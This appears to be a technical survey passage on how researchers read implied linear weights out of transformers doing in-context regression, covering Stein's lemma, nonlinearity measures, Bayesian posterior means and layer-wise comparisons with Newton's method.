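Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, applied the input gradient to classification. Each context held 100 points on a sphere in five dimensions, and each point was labeled by the nearest of five hidden class vectors. The network outputs a probability for each class, so it has five gradients instead of one. They computed the cosine and the distance between the trained network's gradients and those of a reference algorithm, and averaged each over the classes and 100 contexts. For a layer of linear attention, the reference was one step of gradient descent on the classification loss, and the cosine approached 1 during training.

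These gradients are not a complete linear model, because the final softmax makes the probabilities non-linear in the query. With linear attention, the scores before the softmax are linear in the query, so a researcher could recover a weight vector for each class from them. Dragutinović and colleagues also fixed a two-dimensional context, moved the query around a circle, and plotted the predicted class at each point. The linear network had trouble with two classes that occupied small, crowded arcs, and this error is easier to find on the plot than in a list of gradients.

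### Fits in another basis

The same procedure works for any function that is a weighted sum of known features. The researcher replaces each test input x′ with its features Φ(x′) and solves the same least-squares problem. Panwar and colleagues did this with Fourier series, in which the input is a single number between −5 and 5 and the function is

f(x) = a₀ + Σ aₙcos(nπx/5) + Σ bₙsin(nπx/5)

with n running from 1 to 10. The 21 coefficients take the place of the weights. For a fixed context, they collected the network's predictions on a set of test inputs and applied the discrete Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies.

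On m evenly spaced points covering the interval once, the transform is a least-squares fit. The sines and cosines are orthogonal on such a grid, so each coefficient has its own formula:

aₙ = (2/m) Σ ŷⱼcos(nπx′ⱼ/5)

with a sine in place of the cosine for bₙ. The sum aₙ² + bₙ² measures the strength of frequency n, and shifting the function sideways does not change it.

Recovering all 21 coefficients requires at least 21 test points. With 20 points spaced 0.5 apart, the highest-frequency sine, sin(2πx), is zero at every point, so its coefficient cannot be recovered. With more than 21 points, the transform also covers frequencies above 10, which none of the training functions contained, so it can reveal behaviour that a fit restricted to the 21 known features would leave in the residuals.

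Panwar and colleagues used the recovered strengths to look for a preference for simple functions. They gave a network trained on all ten frequencies examples of a function whose highest frequency was 4. After two examples, all ten frequencies had similar strengths in its predictions, and after 21, the strengths of frequencies above 4 were close to zero. A second network, trained on a mixture in which low frequencies were more common, did produce stronger low frequencies from short contexts. So the preference came from the training data, and it was visible in the recovered strengths before the context was long enough to determine the function.

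## What the fit recovers when predictions are not linear

Least squares returns a weight vector for any set of predictions, however far they are from linear, and nothing in softmax attention makes a transformer linear in the query. Suppose the context holds the input (1, 0) with label 1 and the input (−1, 0) with label −1, and one attention head scores each example by its inner product with the query. If the query's first coordinate is u, the scores are u and −u. Softmax turns them into proportions, and the head adds up the labels in those proportions:

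f(x) = (eᵘ − e⁻ᵘ)/(eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ) = tanh u

The prediction rises from 0.76 at u = 1 to 0.96 at u = 2, whereas a linear prediction would double. Because softmax averages the labels, this head can never predict more than the largest label in its context. Training can make the many heads and layers of a full transformer offset one another's curvature, but some curvature may remain.

### The large-sample limit

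Hold the context fixed and write f(x) for the network's prediction on the query x. Dividing both parts of the extraction formula by the number of test inputs T gives

ŵ = (X′ᵀX′/T)⁻¹ (X′ᵀŷ/T)

The first bracket is the average of xxᵀ over the test inputs, and the second is the average of x f(x). As T grows, both approach their expected values, so the implied weights approach

ŵ = Σ⁻¹E[x f(x)], where Σ = E[xxᵀ]

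This vector also minimises the expected squared error E[(f(x) − w·x)²], because setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives E[x(f(x) − w·x)] = 0. The prediction therefore splits into a linear part and a non-linear remainder, f(x) = ŵ·x + r(x), with E[x r(x)] = 0. If the test inputs have mean zero, the remainder is uncorrelated with every coordinate of the query.

If f is linear with weights w, then E[x f(x)] = Σw, the Σ cancels, and the fit returns w for any test distribution. Otherwise the fitted weights depend on the test distribution. For f(x) = x³ in one dimension, the fitted slope is E[x⁴]/E[x²]. With variance 1, this slope is 1 if the inputs are +1 or −1 with equal probability, 1.8 if they are uniform, and 3 if they are Gaussian.

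With standard Gaussian test inputs, the attention head above has implied weights of about (0.61, 0), and the linear fit explains 93 per cent of the variance of its predictions. Ridge regression with λ = 1.3 returns the same weights from this context, so a researcher who looked only at ŵ could mistake the curvature of softmax for a ridge penalty. If the test inputs are doubled, the head's implied weights fall to (0.36, 0), whereas the ridge weights would stay the same because they depend only on the context.

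### The link to the input gradient

For Gaussian test inputs, the limit has a second form. Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, applies when x has the distribution N(0, Σ) and f is smooth and does not grow too fast:

E[x f(x)] = Σ E[∇f(x)]

In one dimension with variance 1, the proof is a single integration by parts. The Gaussian density φ satisfies φ′(x) = −xφ(x), so

∫ x f(x)φ(x) dx = −∫ f(x)φ′(x) dx = ∫ f′(x)φ(x) dx

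In d dimensions the density p satisfies ∇p(x) = −Σ⁻¹x p(x), and the same step works coordinate by coordinate. Multiplying both sides of the lemma by Σ⁻¹ gives

ŵ = E[∇f(x)]

The implied weights are thus the average input gradient over the test distribution. Akyürek and colleagues use Gaussian inputs in their main experiments, and Fu and colleagues use them in all their linear regression experiments, so their fits estimate an average of the gradients that Garg and colleagues computed at individual queries.

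For the rippled function w·x + 0.01·sin(100x₁), the average gradient agrees with the fit because the ripple's contribution averages to e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The fit needs fewer queries to reach the same accuracy. In 20 dimensions, an average of 100 gradients typically misses the first weight by about 0.07, compared with about 0.0008 for a fit to 100 predictions.

The lemma fails for functions with jumps, such as the average label of the three nearest inputs, because the jumps affect the fit but not the gradient. Garg and colleagues note that their transformer is fully differentiable, so it has no such jumps.

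### A cubic example

Let u = a·x for a vector a of length 1, and suppose the network predicts

f(x) = u + 0.1u³

With standard Gaussian test inputs, u is also standard Gaussian, so the averages of u², u⁴ and u⁶ are 1, 3 and 15. The fitted slope along a is E[u f] = 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The predictions have variance 1 + 0.6 + 0.15 = 1.75, and the linear part accounts for 1.3² = 1.69 of it, or 97 per cent. The remainder is 0.1(u³ − 3u), with variance 0.06. Scaling the test inputs by s changes the slope to 1 + 0.3s².

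| Scale of test inputs | Implied weights | Variance explained | Cosine with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.075a | 99.7% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.3a | 97% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2a | 83% | 1 |
| 3 | 3.7a | 74% | 1 |

The implied weights more than triple in length from the first row to the last, but their direction is exactly right in every row. A cosine of 1 with a reference estimator is therefore no evidence that the network is linear.

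The direction of the gradient also fails to reveal the nonlinearity. The gradient here is (1 + 0.3u²)a, which is parallel to a at every query and changes only in length. The near-perfect alignment that Garg and colleagues found between gradients and the projected true weights is therefore compatible with such a function. Their plots of the prediction along a line through the origin would reveal the curvature, but the plots cover only three prompts.

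### Why the direction survives

The cubic is a single-index model, meaning that f(x) = g(a·x) for some function g of one variable. David Brillinger showed in the early 1980s that, for Gaussian inputs, least squares recovers a up to a constant factor. This follows from Stein's lemma, by which ŵ equals the expected gradient of f. The gradient is g′(a·x)a, so ŵ = E[g′(a·x)]a.

With standard Gaussian inputs, the implied weights can point along a even when g is not smooth. The part of x perpendicular to a is independent of u and averages to zero, so E[x g(u)] = E[u g(u)]a. For example, if g returns only the sign of u (+1 or −1), the implied weights are 0.80a. They have a cosine of exactly 1 with a and explain 64 per cent of the variance.

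Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, analysed the practice of treating non-linear measurements of an unknown signal as if they were noisy linear ones. The generalized Lasso is least squares restricted to a set of plausible signals, such as vectors with few non-zero entries. Their guarantees for Gaussian measurements allow g to be discontinuous, many-to-one and unknown, and the covariance of the measurements can be unknown too. The guarantees cover one-bit compressed sensing, where only the sign of each measurement is kept. According to *Lifting high-dimensional nonlinear models with Gaussian regressors* (2017), a few easily computed parameters capture the whole effect of the non-linearity on the estimate. This robustness is useful for estimating a but a drawback for finding out whether g is a straight line.

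The fit does not always recover the direction. When g is even, as in g(u) = u², the factor E[u g(u)] is zero and the fit returns no direction. Recovery can also fail when the inputs are not Gaussian. *The Mismatch Principle* (2018) describes the generalized Lasso's inconsistency for non-Gaussian inputs as its most important shortcoming in single-index models, meaning that the estimate need not converge to a even with unlimited data.

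The fit can match the predictions perfectly and still recover the wrong direction. Let a = (0.6, 0.8), let f(x) be the sign of a·x, and let each input coordinate be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The second coordinate always outweighs the first, so f(x) = x₂. The fit returns (0, 1) and explains all of the variance, but its cosine with a is only 0.8. With standard Gaussian inputs, the fit to the same function returns (0.48, 0.64), which has the right direction but explains only 64 per cent of the variance.

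A transformer's prediction need not be a single-index function either, because attention compares the query with every input in the context. Stein's lemma still holds, but the average gradient mixes several directions in proportions that depend on the test distribution. For f(x) = x₁ + 0.1x₂³, the implied weights are (1, 0.3) with standard Gaussian inputs and (1, 1.2) with inputs twice as large, and their cosine similarity is 0.83. If the direction changes with the input scale, the prediction is non-linear, but some non-linear predictions give the same direction at every scale.

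### The gap between SPD and ILWD

The two measures that Akyürek and colleagues use, prediction difference (SPD) and implied-weight distance (ILWD), together contain an estimate of the non-linearity. For a given context, let two methods predict f₁(x) = w₁·x + r₁(x) and f₂(x) = w₂·x + r₂(x), and let Δ = w₁ − w₂. Expanding the square gives

E[(f₁ − f₂)²] = ΔᵀΣΔ + 2Δ·E[x(r₁ − r₂)] + E[(r₁ − r₂)²]

The middle term is zero because E[x r(x)] = 0 for both remainders. If Σ is the identity, the first term is ‖Δ‖², and averaging over contexts gives

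SPD = ILWD + E[(r₁ − r₂)²]

When the second method is linear, as OLS is, r₂ is zero and the gap between SPD and ILWD is the network's mean squared remainder. For example, comparing the cubic with the linear rule a·x under standard Gaussian inputs gives an SPD of 0.15 and an ILWD of 0.09, and the gap of 0.06 is the variance of the remainder found above. The second method should be linear because two non-linear methods with the same remainder have no gap. If Σ is not the identity, the mean squared remainder is SPD minus ΔᵀΣΔ instead of SPD minus ILWD.

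The subtraction also requires many test inputs, because sampling error in ŵ inflates the measured ILWD. Under a rough model where the deviations are independent with variance δ², the measured gap is 89 per cent of the true gap with 200 test inputs in 20 dimensions. With only 40 inputs, the sampling error slightly exceeds the true gap, so ILWD would be larger than SPD even for a non-linear network.

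In eight dimensions without noise, Akyürek and colleagues found that SPD and ILWD between the transformer and OLS, each divided by the dimension, were below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The mean squared remainder cannot exceed SPD, and the labels have a variance of 1 on this scale, so the remainder is less than 1 per cent of the label variance. This bound is tight for long contexts. With a single example, however, the OLS predictions have only an eighth of the variance of the labels, so a remainder of 0.01 would be 8 per cent of the variance of the predictions.

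### What to report besides the weights

The most direct check of linearity is explained variance, or R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared residuals to the variance of the predictions. Akyürek and colleagues report it in an appendix for the eight-dimensional problem. They found that the predictions gradually become linear while the context has fewer examples than dimensions, and concluded that the functions the network learns in context are "not purely linear". This nonlinearity qualifies the match with OLS in their main results, since ILWD compares only the closest linear maps.

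R² can rise even when the remainder does not shrink. If the remainder stayed at 0.005 on the scale above and the network otherwise followed OLS, R² would still rise from 96 per cent with one example to 99.5 per cent with eight, because the predictions grow as the context determines more of the weights. A report should therefore also give the size of the residuals in the units of the labels.

Both figures should come from test inputs that were not used in the fit. Fitting d weights to T predictions absorbs part of the remainder, so the residuals on the fitted inputs are too small. Under the rough model, with 40 inputs in 20 dimensions, their mean square is half of δ². On fresh inputs it is about twice δ², because errors in the fitted weights add to the remainder. With 200 inputs, the two values are 0.9δ² and 1.11δ², which bracket δ² closely.

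Refitting at other input scales can reveal nonlinearity that seems minor from R² alone. At the ordinary scale, 97 per cent explained variance suggests that the cubic is nearly linear, but doubling the test inputs raises its fitted slope from 1.3 to 2.2. For f(x) = u + 0.5(u² − 1), however, refitting misses the curvature because the implied weights equal a at every scale. Only the R² of 67 per cent at the ordinary scale reveals it.

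A refit with rescaled queries must keep the same context, because rescaling the context inputs too would give the network a different regression problem. Factors of a half and two are reasonable, since Garg and colleagues' network remained accurate when they rescaled only the query by these factors.

Neither Akyürek and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report refits at other scales, and Fu and colleagues give no R² or residuals for the linear fit. They do report a different residual, the distance from the implied weights to the span of the context's inputs. Newton's iteration always returns weights in that span, as does any method that multiplies Xᵀy by a sum of powers of S. Fu and colleagues found that the transformer's implied weights lie close to the span even when the context has fewer examples than dimensions, and take this as further support for their account.

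That test provides little evidence about linearity. If a network uses the query only through its inner products with the context's inputs, its gradient with respect to the query is always a linear combination of those inputs. By Stein's lemma, the implied weights are then also in the span of the inputs, whether or not the network is linear. For example, the attention head that computes tanh u is nonlinear but passes the test exactly.

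The query-scaling experiment of Garg and colleagues is the closest these papers come to a refit, though they measured error against the true function and did not fit weights. If the true function were 1.3u and the network computed the cubic, its mean squared error would be 0.06 on ordinary queries and 7.1 on queries twice as long, a thirtyfold rise after allowing for the larger labels. Garg and colleagues found only a small increase when they doubled the query, so their network is unlikely to have curvature as strong as the cubic's.

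## Final predictions compared with least squares and Bayesian estimators

When the non-linear remainder is small, the implied weights summarise a network's predictions well, so researchers can compare them with the weights of known estimators. Akyürek and colleagues did this for a network with 16 layers, 4 attention heads and a hidden size of 512, which had the lowest validation loss of the sizes they tried. They trained it for 500,000 steps on noiseless eight-dimensional problems, with 40 examples per sequence and standard Gaussian weights and inputs.

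Akyürek and colleagues compared the network with OLS, ridge regression, two nearest-neighbour averages, one gradient step on the whole context, and one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which takes a step on each example in turn. OLS matched the network best, with SPD and ILWD below 0.01 per dimension at almost every context length. The other methods were clearly further away, especially the nearest-neighbour averages.

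The match is informative mainly for contexts with fewer than eight examples, where the network's implied weights were close to the minimum-norm solution. With eight or more, every method that fits the noiseless labels exactly gives the same answer.

The 0.01 threshold is loose for the shortest contexts. After one example, OLS and ridge with λ = 1 differ by only about 0.003 on this scale, so a network could be within 0.01 of both. The two methods differ more as the number of examples approaches eight, because S then has small eigenvalues, and ridge shrinks the estimate most in the corresponding directions.

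### Noise, depth and width

In a second experiment, Akyürek and colleagues added noise of variance σ² to the labels and varied the prior variance τ² of the weights. For every combination of the two, the ridge penalty that best matched the network was σ²/τ², the penalty that gives the posterior mean. The network's predictions therefore did not always match those of OLS.

They then removed the noise and varied the network's size. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge, and those with eight or more were closest to OLS. Increasing the hidden size had a similar effect. Predictions became close to ridge at a hidden size of about 16 for eight-dimensional inputs and 32 for sixteen-dimensional inputs. The Sherman–Morrison construction would need 64 and 256 numbers, respectively, just to store its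 matrix, so the trained networks use their hidden states more efficiently.

Only the first of these experiments used implied weights:

| Experiment | Measure | Closest method |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no noise | SPD and ILWD | OLS |
| Varying noise and prior variance | SPD only | Ridge with λ = σ²/τ² |
| Varying depth, no noise | SPD only | Gradient step (1 layer), ridge (2–4), OLS (8 or more) |
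| Varying hidden size, no noise | SPD only | Ridge, then OLS as the size grows |

The missing ILWD values would not change the ranking of the linear methods because, with standard Gaussian queries, SPD exceeds ILWD by the network's mean squared remainder, which is the same for every linear method. But we cannot tell from SPD alone why a match is poor. The one-layer network's implied weights may have differed from those of the gradient step, or its predictions may have been nonlinear in the query.

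The ranking also depends on which methods were compared. Akyürek and colleagues included one gradient step on the whole context but not two or five, and gradient descent that stops early shrinks the weights much as ridge does. The predictions of the two- to four-layer networks might therefore be closer to those of a few gradient steps than to those of ridge.

Without noise, OLS is the best estimator, so the smaller networks were not computing the optimum. Panwar and colleagues suggest that small networks resemble gradient descent because it is the best approximation to Bayesian inference that they have the capacity to compute. Mahankali and colleagues proved a similar result for one layer of linear attention, but their theorem does not cover the softmax networks in these experiments.

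### Why the best prediction is linear in the query

A network with low loss on linear tasks must make nearly linear predictions, whatever the prior over the weights. Suppose y = w·x + ε, where the noise ε averages zero. For a fixed context D and query x, a prediction p has the expected squared error

E[(y − p)² | x, D] = Var(y | x, D) + (E[y | x, D] − p)²

The first term does not depend on p, so the best prediction is E[y | x, D]. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives the general form of this result, in which the best prediction is the posterior mean of the function's value. For a linear task,

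E[y | x, D] = E[w | x, D]·x = E[w | D]·x

The first step holds because the noise has zero mean. The second holds if the query is independent of w given the context, so that the query adds no information about the weights. Neither step assumes that the weights are Gaussian.

The result can fail when the query distribution depends on the task. Suppose the context is empty and the single weight is either 3 or −3. If tasks with weight 3 have only positive queries and tasks with weight −3 have only negative ones, the best prediction is 3|x|, which is not linear. Raj and Reddy allow such dependence in the general theory of *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026). In their regression problem, however, all tasks share one input distribution, as in those of Akyürek and Panwar.

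The argument also applies to nearly optimal networks. A network's excess loss, its expected squared error minus the lowest possible value, equals its SPD from the posterior mean. With standard Gaussian queries, that SPD is again the sum of the ILWD and the mean squared remainder. If a network is within 0.01 of the lowest possible loss, its mean squared remainder and the expected squared distance of its implied weights from the posterior mean are therefore each at most 0.01. This holds however the network computes its predictions, so near-linearity in the query follows from low loss and gives no further information about what the network has learned.

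The informative part is how the implied weights change with the context. Ridge multiplies Xᵀy by a matrix that depends only on the inputs, so doubling every label doubles its weights. A finite list of tasks behaves differently. Turnbull and Simon write the log of each listed task's share in the average, up to a constant, as

(t·Xᵀy − ½ tᵀSt)/σ²

Both this estimate and ridge depend on the context only through S and Xᵀy. Doubling the labels doubles Xᵀy but leaves S unchanged, which changes the proportions in which this estimate averages the tasks. The estimate is therefore not linear in the labels, though it is always linear in the query.

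### A mixture of two kinds of task

Panwar and colleagues tested a prior under which the posterior mean is very different from the OLS estimate. Each task has ten weights. The first is +3 or −3 with equal probability, the other nine are standard Gaussian, and the labels have no noise.

If the first weight were known to be +3, one could subtract its contribution from every label and fit the other nine by minimum-norm least squares. The same works for −3. The posterior mean averages the two solutions in proportion to their probabilities given the context. If +3 has a probability of 70 per cent, the first weight of the posterior mean is

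0.7·3 + 0.3·(−3) = 1.2

A first weight of 1.2 minimises the expected squared error, even though no training task has that weight. With standard Gaussian queries, the first weight contributes 7.56 to this error, compared with 10.8 if the prediction uses +3.

A single example can lead to this probability. Suppose its input has first coordinate 1, the squares of its other nine coordinates sum to 9, and its label is 1.27. The other weights must then contribute −1.73 if the first weight is +3, or 4.27 if it is −3. Their contribution has variance 9, so −1.73 is 2.3 times as likely as 4.27, which gives +3 a probability of 70 per cent. OLS would give a first weight of only 0.13. Doubling the label to 2.54 raises the first weight of the posterior mean from 1.2 to 2.07, whereas any ridge estimate would double.

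Panwar and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on this mixture and extracted its implied weights using 20 test inputs per context. The implied weights were almost identical to the mixture's posterior mean at every context length. The first weight was near 0 for an empty context and moved towards +3 or −3 as examples accumulated.

Establishing this requires the comparison within each context, because the average path of the first weight is not enough. A network whose first weight was +3 in 70 per cent of contexts and −3 in the rest would also average 1.2. But where the posterior mean has a first weight of 1.2, a first weight of +3 would add 0.32 to the mean squared error over the ten weights, and the measured error was close to zero.

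Panwar and colleagues also built contexts in which the first coordinate of every input was zero, so the labels contained no information about the first weight. The implied first weight stayed near 0 however many examples the context held. Since 0 could be a default value, a second network is more informative. They trained it on a mixture in which +3 was twice as common as −3, which gives the first weight a prior mean of 1. This network's implied first weight was about 1 for an empty context and stayed there when the examples were uninformative.

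They conclude that the network does not need to recognise the type of task before solving it, because the posterior mean combines recognising and solving. The implied weights rule out a network that picks one type and ignores the other. But a network could compute the probability of each type and the solution for each type in separate steps, then average the solutions weighted by those probabilities, and its implied weights would be the same.

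### How much a match reveals about the prior

Even an exact match with the posterior mean in one context does not identify the prior. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) compare two priors on a problem with two weights and a single example, the input (1, 1) with label 1. One prior is Gaussian. The other is a spike-and-slab prior, which concentrates some of its probability near zero and spreads the rest widely. Both give a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5), so both predict 0 for the query (1, −1). But the distribution of labels for that query has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior.

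Aswadi and colleagues recover the whole distribution over weight vectors by having the network generate labels for further inputs, adding each input and its label to the prompt, and fitting a weight vector to the completed sequence. Repeating this many times gives a sample of weight vectors instead of a single average. The method requires a network that outputs a probability distribution over labels, but the networks of Akyürek and Panwar output one number.

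Comparing many contexts narrows down the prior much further. For a finite list of tasks and Gaussian noise, Turnbull and Simon show that the posterior mean is σ² times the gradient, with respect to Xᵀy, of the log of a sum over the tasks. The same derivation works for any prior if an average over the prior replaces the sum:

E[w | D] = σ²∇ log Z(Xᵀy), where Z(b) = E[exp((w·b − ½ wᵀSw)/σ²)]

If S is invertible and the posterior mean is known for every value of Xᵀy, those means determine Z up to a constant factor, and Z determines the prior. Two different priors can therefore give the same posterior mean in some contexts but not in all. In the example with two weights, the means are the same because the input (1, 1) multiplies both weights by the same number. An input such as (2, 1) would generally give different means. In practice, a researcher has only a limited number of contexts and the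 network only approximates the posterior mean, so similar priors remain hard to tell apart.

### Sparse, sign-vector, low-rank and skewed priors

Panwar and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other priors, training a separate network for each. Three of the tasks had 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. The low-rank task had 100 dimensions and up to 114 examples, and needed a larger, 24-layer network. The labels had no noise.

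| Prior on the weights | Reference estimator | Examples for exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with variances proportional to 1/i² | Exact posterior mean | 20 |
| 3 non-zero weights out of 20 | Lasso | about 15 |
| 20 weights of +1 or −1 | Smallest maximum absolute weight | 10 |
| 10×10 matrix of rank 1 | Smallest nuclear norm | 57 |

The Lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The last column gives the full dimension for the skewed prior and theoretical recovery bounds for the other three.

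The skewed prior gives the clearest result because its posterior mean has an exact formula. The posterior mean is the vector that minimises wᵀΣ⁻¹w among the weights that fit the context, where Σ is the prior covariance. If two weights have prior variances 1 and 1/4 and the context is one input (1, 1) with label 1, the posterior mean is (0.8, 0.2), because the weight with more variance accounts for more of the label. OLS would give (0.5, 0.5). The network's implied weights nearly matched the posterior mean at every context length.

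For the other three priors, the networks predicted better than OLS and solved the tasks with fewer examples than dimensions. After enough examples, their implied weights agreed with those of the reference estimators. In the individual tasks that Panwar and colleagues plotted, the sparse pattern and the values near +1 and −1 appeared in the implied weights after about 10 examples. On the low-rank task, the network had a lower error than nuclear-norm minimisation.

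These three matches are weaker evidence for Bayesian inference because none of the reference estimators is the posterior mean. The Lasso, for instance, approximates the most probable weight vector, not the average one. Once the context is long enough for exact recovery, every successful method returns the true weights, so agreement with contexts that long does not favour one method over another.

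To compare the networks with the posterior mean more directly, Panwar and colleagues approximated it by random sampling on smaller problems, with 8 dimensions for sign vectors and 16 for low-rank matrices. The networks' prediction errors were close to the samplers' and occasionally slightly lower, which Panwar and colleagues attribute to inaccurate sampling. This check did not compare implied weights.

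### Preferences that come from the training data

A Bayesian predictor can appear to prefer simple functions if simple functions are common in its training data. In the Fourier experiment described earlier, low frequencies dominated the network's predictions after short contexts only when the training mixture contained more of them. When Panwar and colleagues instead trained a network on functions with frequencies up to 5, with high frequencies more common, its predictions from short contexts contained mostly high frequencies.

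The network learned the high-frequency mixture more slowly, and it failed to learn the mixture at all when frequencies went up to 10.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar preference in linear regression. Half of the training tasks used all d weights, and the other half used only the first d/2, with the rest set to zero. When a context from a simple task held between d/2 and d examples, least squares could fit it exactly with either all the weights or only the first half. The network's predictions were much closer to those of the simpler fit.

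The posterior mean explains this result. If d = 20 and ten weights fit 15 noiseless labels exactly, the task is almost certainly simple, because labels generated by 20 random weights would practically never allow such a fit. When Deora and colleagues trained a network only on the complex tasks, the preference for the simpler fit did not appear. They compared predictions, not implied weights.

### Departures from the posterior mean

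The posterior mean minimises the training loss, but training does not always reach it. When Panwar and colleagues first trained a network on equal numbers of dense and sparse tasks, it predicted like OLS on both, although the Lasso does much better on sparse tasks. They suspected that the dense tasks dominated the loss, because their labels had a variance of 20, against 3 for the sparse ones. When they rescaled the labels to equal variance, or raised the share of sparse tasks to 87 per cent, the network followed OLS on dense tasks and the Lasso on sparse ones, both in its predictions and in its implied weights.

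With the larger share of sparse tasks, the outcome also depended on how long training lasted. Without a curriculum that began with easier problems, the network still matched OLS after 500,000 steps but had learned both kinds of task by 800,000. A match with OLS can therefore be an intermediate stage of training rather than the final result.

Training on a finite list of tasks led to another departure. Panwar and colleagues used a set-up from Allan Raventós and colleagues, with eight dimensions, up to 15 noisy examples, and lists of 2 to about a million weight vectors, and tested the networks on new Gaussian tasks. With up to 64 listed tasks, the networks ended training close to the finite-list posterior mean. With 128 to 2,048, they first matched ridge, then drifted to a point between the two estimators. With 4,096 or more, they matched ridge throughout training, even though the finite-list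 estimate has the lower training loss.

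## Weights read layer by layer

Every regression method that runs to completion on noiseless data ends at the OLS weights, so the final weights cannot show how a network reached them. The methods' intermediate estimates differ, so Fu and colleagues extracted implied weights at every layer of a transformer and compared them with those of known algorithms at intermediate steps.

Fu and colleagues used the same 12-layer design as Garg and colleagues, and their tasks also have 20 dimensions and up to 40 noiseless examples. Training fits the readout to the last layer only, so Fu and colleagues froze all the other parameters and trained a new readout for each layer. Each readout is a linear map from the 256 numbers at the query's position to a prediction. It is the same for every context, so any information about a particular task has to come from the activations. The fit described earlier then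 turns each layer's predictions into implied weights.

### Best-matching steps

To compare a layer with an algorithm, Fu and colleagues run the algorithm for increasing numbers of steps and record which number gives the closest match to the layer. Suppose the OLS weights are (1, 1), and gradient descent starts from (0, 0), with each step closing half the remaining gap in the first weight and a tenth in the second. Two, three and four steps give (0.75, 0.19), (0.88, 0.27) and (0.94, 0.34). If a layer's implied weights are (0.9, 0.3), their cosine similarities with these are 0.997, 0.9998 and 0.9996, so the best match is three steps.

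They apply this procedure to both the cosine between implied weights and the cosine between lists of prediction errors. Each list holds a method's errors on one sequence after 1, 2, and so on up to 40 examples.

A layer's errors can be similar to another method's even when the layer has learned nothing. If the labels are 2, −1 and 3, a layer that always predicts zero has errors of −2, 1 and −3. A method that predicts a fifth of each label has errors of −1.6, 0.8 and −2.4, and the cosine similarity between the two lists is 1. This probably explains why the first two layers' errors have a similarity of 0.92 with those of one round of Newton's iteration, even though the similarity between their implied weights is about zero.

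From the third layer on, the two measures agree on Newton's iteration:

| Layer | Newton rounds (errors) | Newton rounds (weights) | Gradient steps (errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 50 |
| 6 | 10 | 11 | 50 |
| 7 | 14 | 14 | about 200 |
| 8 | 16–19 | 15 or more | 400–1,000 |
| 9 | 20 | 18 or more | 900 or more |

A range means that the similarities tie to three decimals. The gradient steps come from a grid of 1, 50, 100 and so on. Each layer from 3 to 9 adds about three Newton iterations, while the matching number of gradient steps grows exponentially. The last few layers have essentially converged to OLS.

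The two trends are really one finding, because each follows from the other. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s, Newton's iteration starts with a gap of 1 − αs² and squares it in every round, which leaves (1 − αs²)^(2ᵏ) after k rounds. Gradient descent leaves (1 − ηs/n)ʲ after j steps. Newton has then closed most of the gap wherever s is above roughly 2^(−k/2)/√α, and gradient descent wherever s is above roughly n/(ηj). Setting these thresholds equal gives

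j ≈ (n√α/η)·2^(k/2)

The number of gradient steps needed to match Newton's method therefore doubles with every two Newton rounds. If both methods start near their largest safe settings, the constant factor is about 1, so 10, 14 and 20 rounds correspond to about 32, 128 and 1,024 gradient steps. The table lists 50, about 200, and 900 or more for those rounds.

Closeness of fit does not favour Newton's iteration. From layer 6 on, the implied weights are slightly closer to gradient descent's than to Newton's, with similarities of 0.978 and 0.974 at the last layer. Gradient descent fits layers 3 to 5 worse, but by the formula its best matches there would be at about 2, 6 and 16 steps, and the grid includes no step counts between 1 and 50. The evidence against gradient descent is therefore the number of steps it needs to match the network. It needs 900 by layer 9, whereas a network that took one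 gradient step per layer would have taken 9.

### Uneven inputs and recurrent networks

Gradient descent slows down on badly conditioned data, so such data is a useful test. Fu and colleagues trained a network on the uneven inputs described earlier, whose covariance has a condition number of 100. They drew new random eigenvectors for each sequence, so a fixed preconditioner like the one Ahn and colleagues found in linear networks would not help. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer's prediction errors still matched about 21 rounds of Newton's iteration, as they had on evenly spread inputs.

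The implied weights show the same trend less clearly. The best-matching number of rounds rises from 3 at layer 3 to 20 at layer 8, but the similarity at the last layer is only 0.935, compared with 0.988 for the errors. Mistakes along the weak directions barely affect the predictions, so the training loss hardly penalises them. Gradient descent's similarity at the last layer is 0.933 and still rising after 3,000 steps, the most that Fu and colleagues tried.

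They report both measures for one other network, which has a single attention head per layer and whose implied weights advance by two or three Newton rounds per layer. They compare only errors for a 24-layer network, for noisy labels, and for the other algorithms discussed below.

One comparison tracks only the implied weights as the context grows. At the last layer, these weights agree with OLS once there is more than one example, except that agreement dips at around 20 examples. At that point S has very small eigenvalues, and an iteration that stops early has not yet recovered the weights along the corresponding eigenvectors. The transformer's agreement with Newton's iteration at its best-matching step does not dip there.

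Fu and colleagues also trained a 10-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size. A readout on its first layer predicted as well as the full network, with about the same error as five Newton rounds. Like gradient descent that processes one example at a time, the LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones. These results are based on prediction errors, not implied weights.

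### Other second-order methods

First-order methods use only the gradient of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature, which for squared error is given by S. BFGS, a second-order method, builds an estimate of the inverse of S from changes in the gradient. Fu and colleagues found that layers 6 to 11 also match BFGS steps linearly, so they claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, not Newton's iteration in particular.

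Two methods that require less computation, limited-memory BFGS and conjugate gradient, needed more and more steps to match each successive layer. Conjugate gradient combines successive gradients so that each new step preserves the progress of earlier ones.

The comparison with conjugate gradient is less decisive than it sounds, because from layer 3 on, the network's errors are at least as similar to those of conjugate gradient as to those of Newton's iteration. The best-matching numbers of conjugate gradient steps are 1, 2, 4 and 7 for layers 3 to 6, then 12 to 18 for layer 7 and 24 to 34 for layer 8. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient solves a 20-dimensional problem in at most 20 steps, so matches beyond 20 reflect rounding error.

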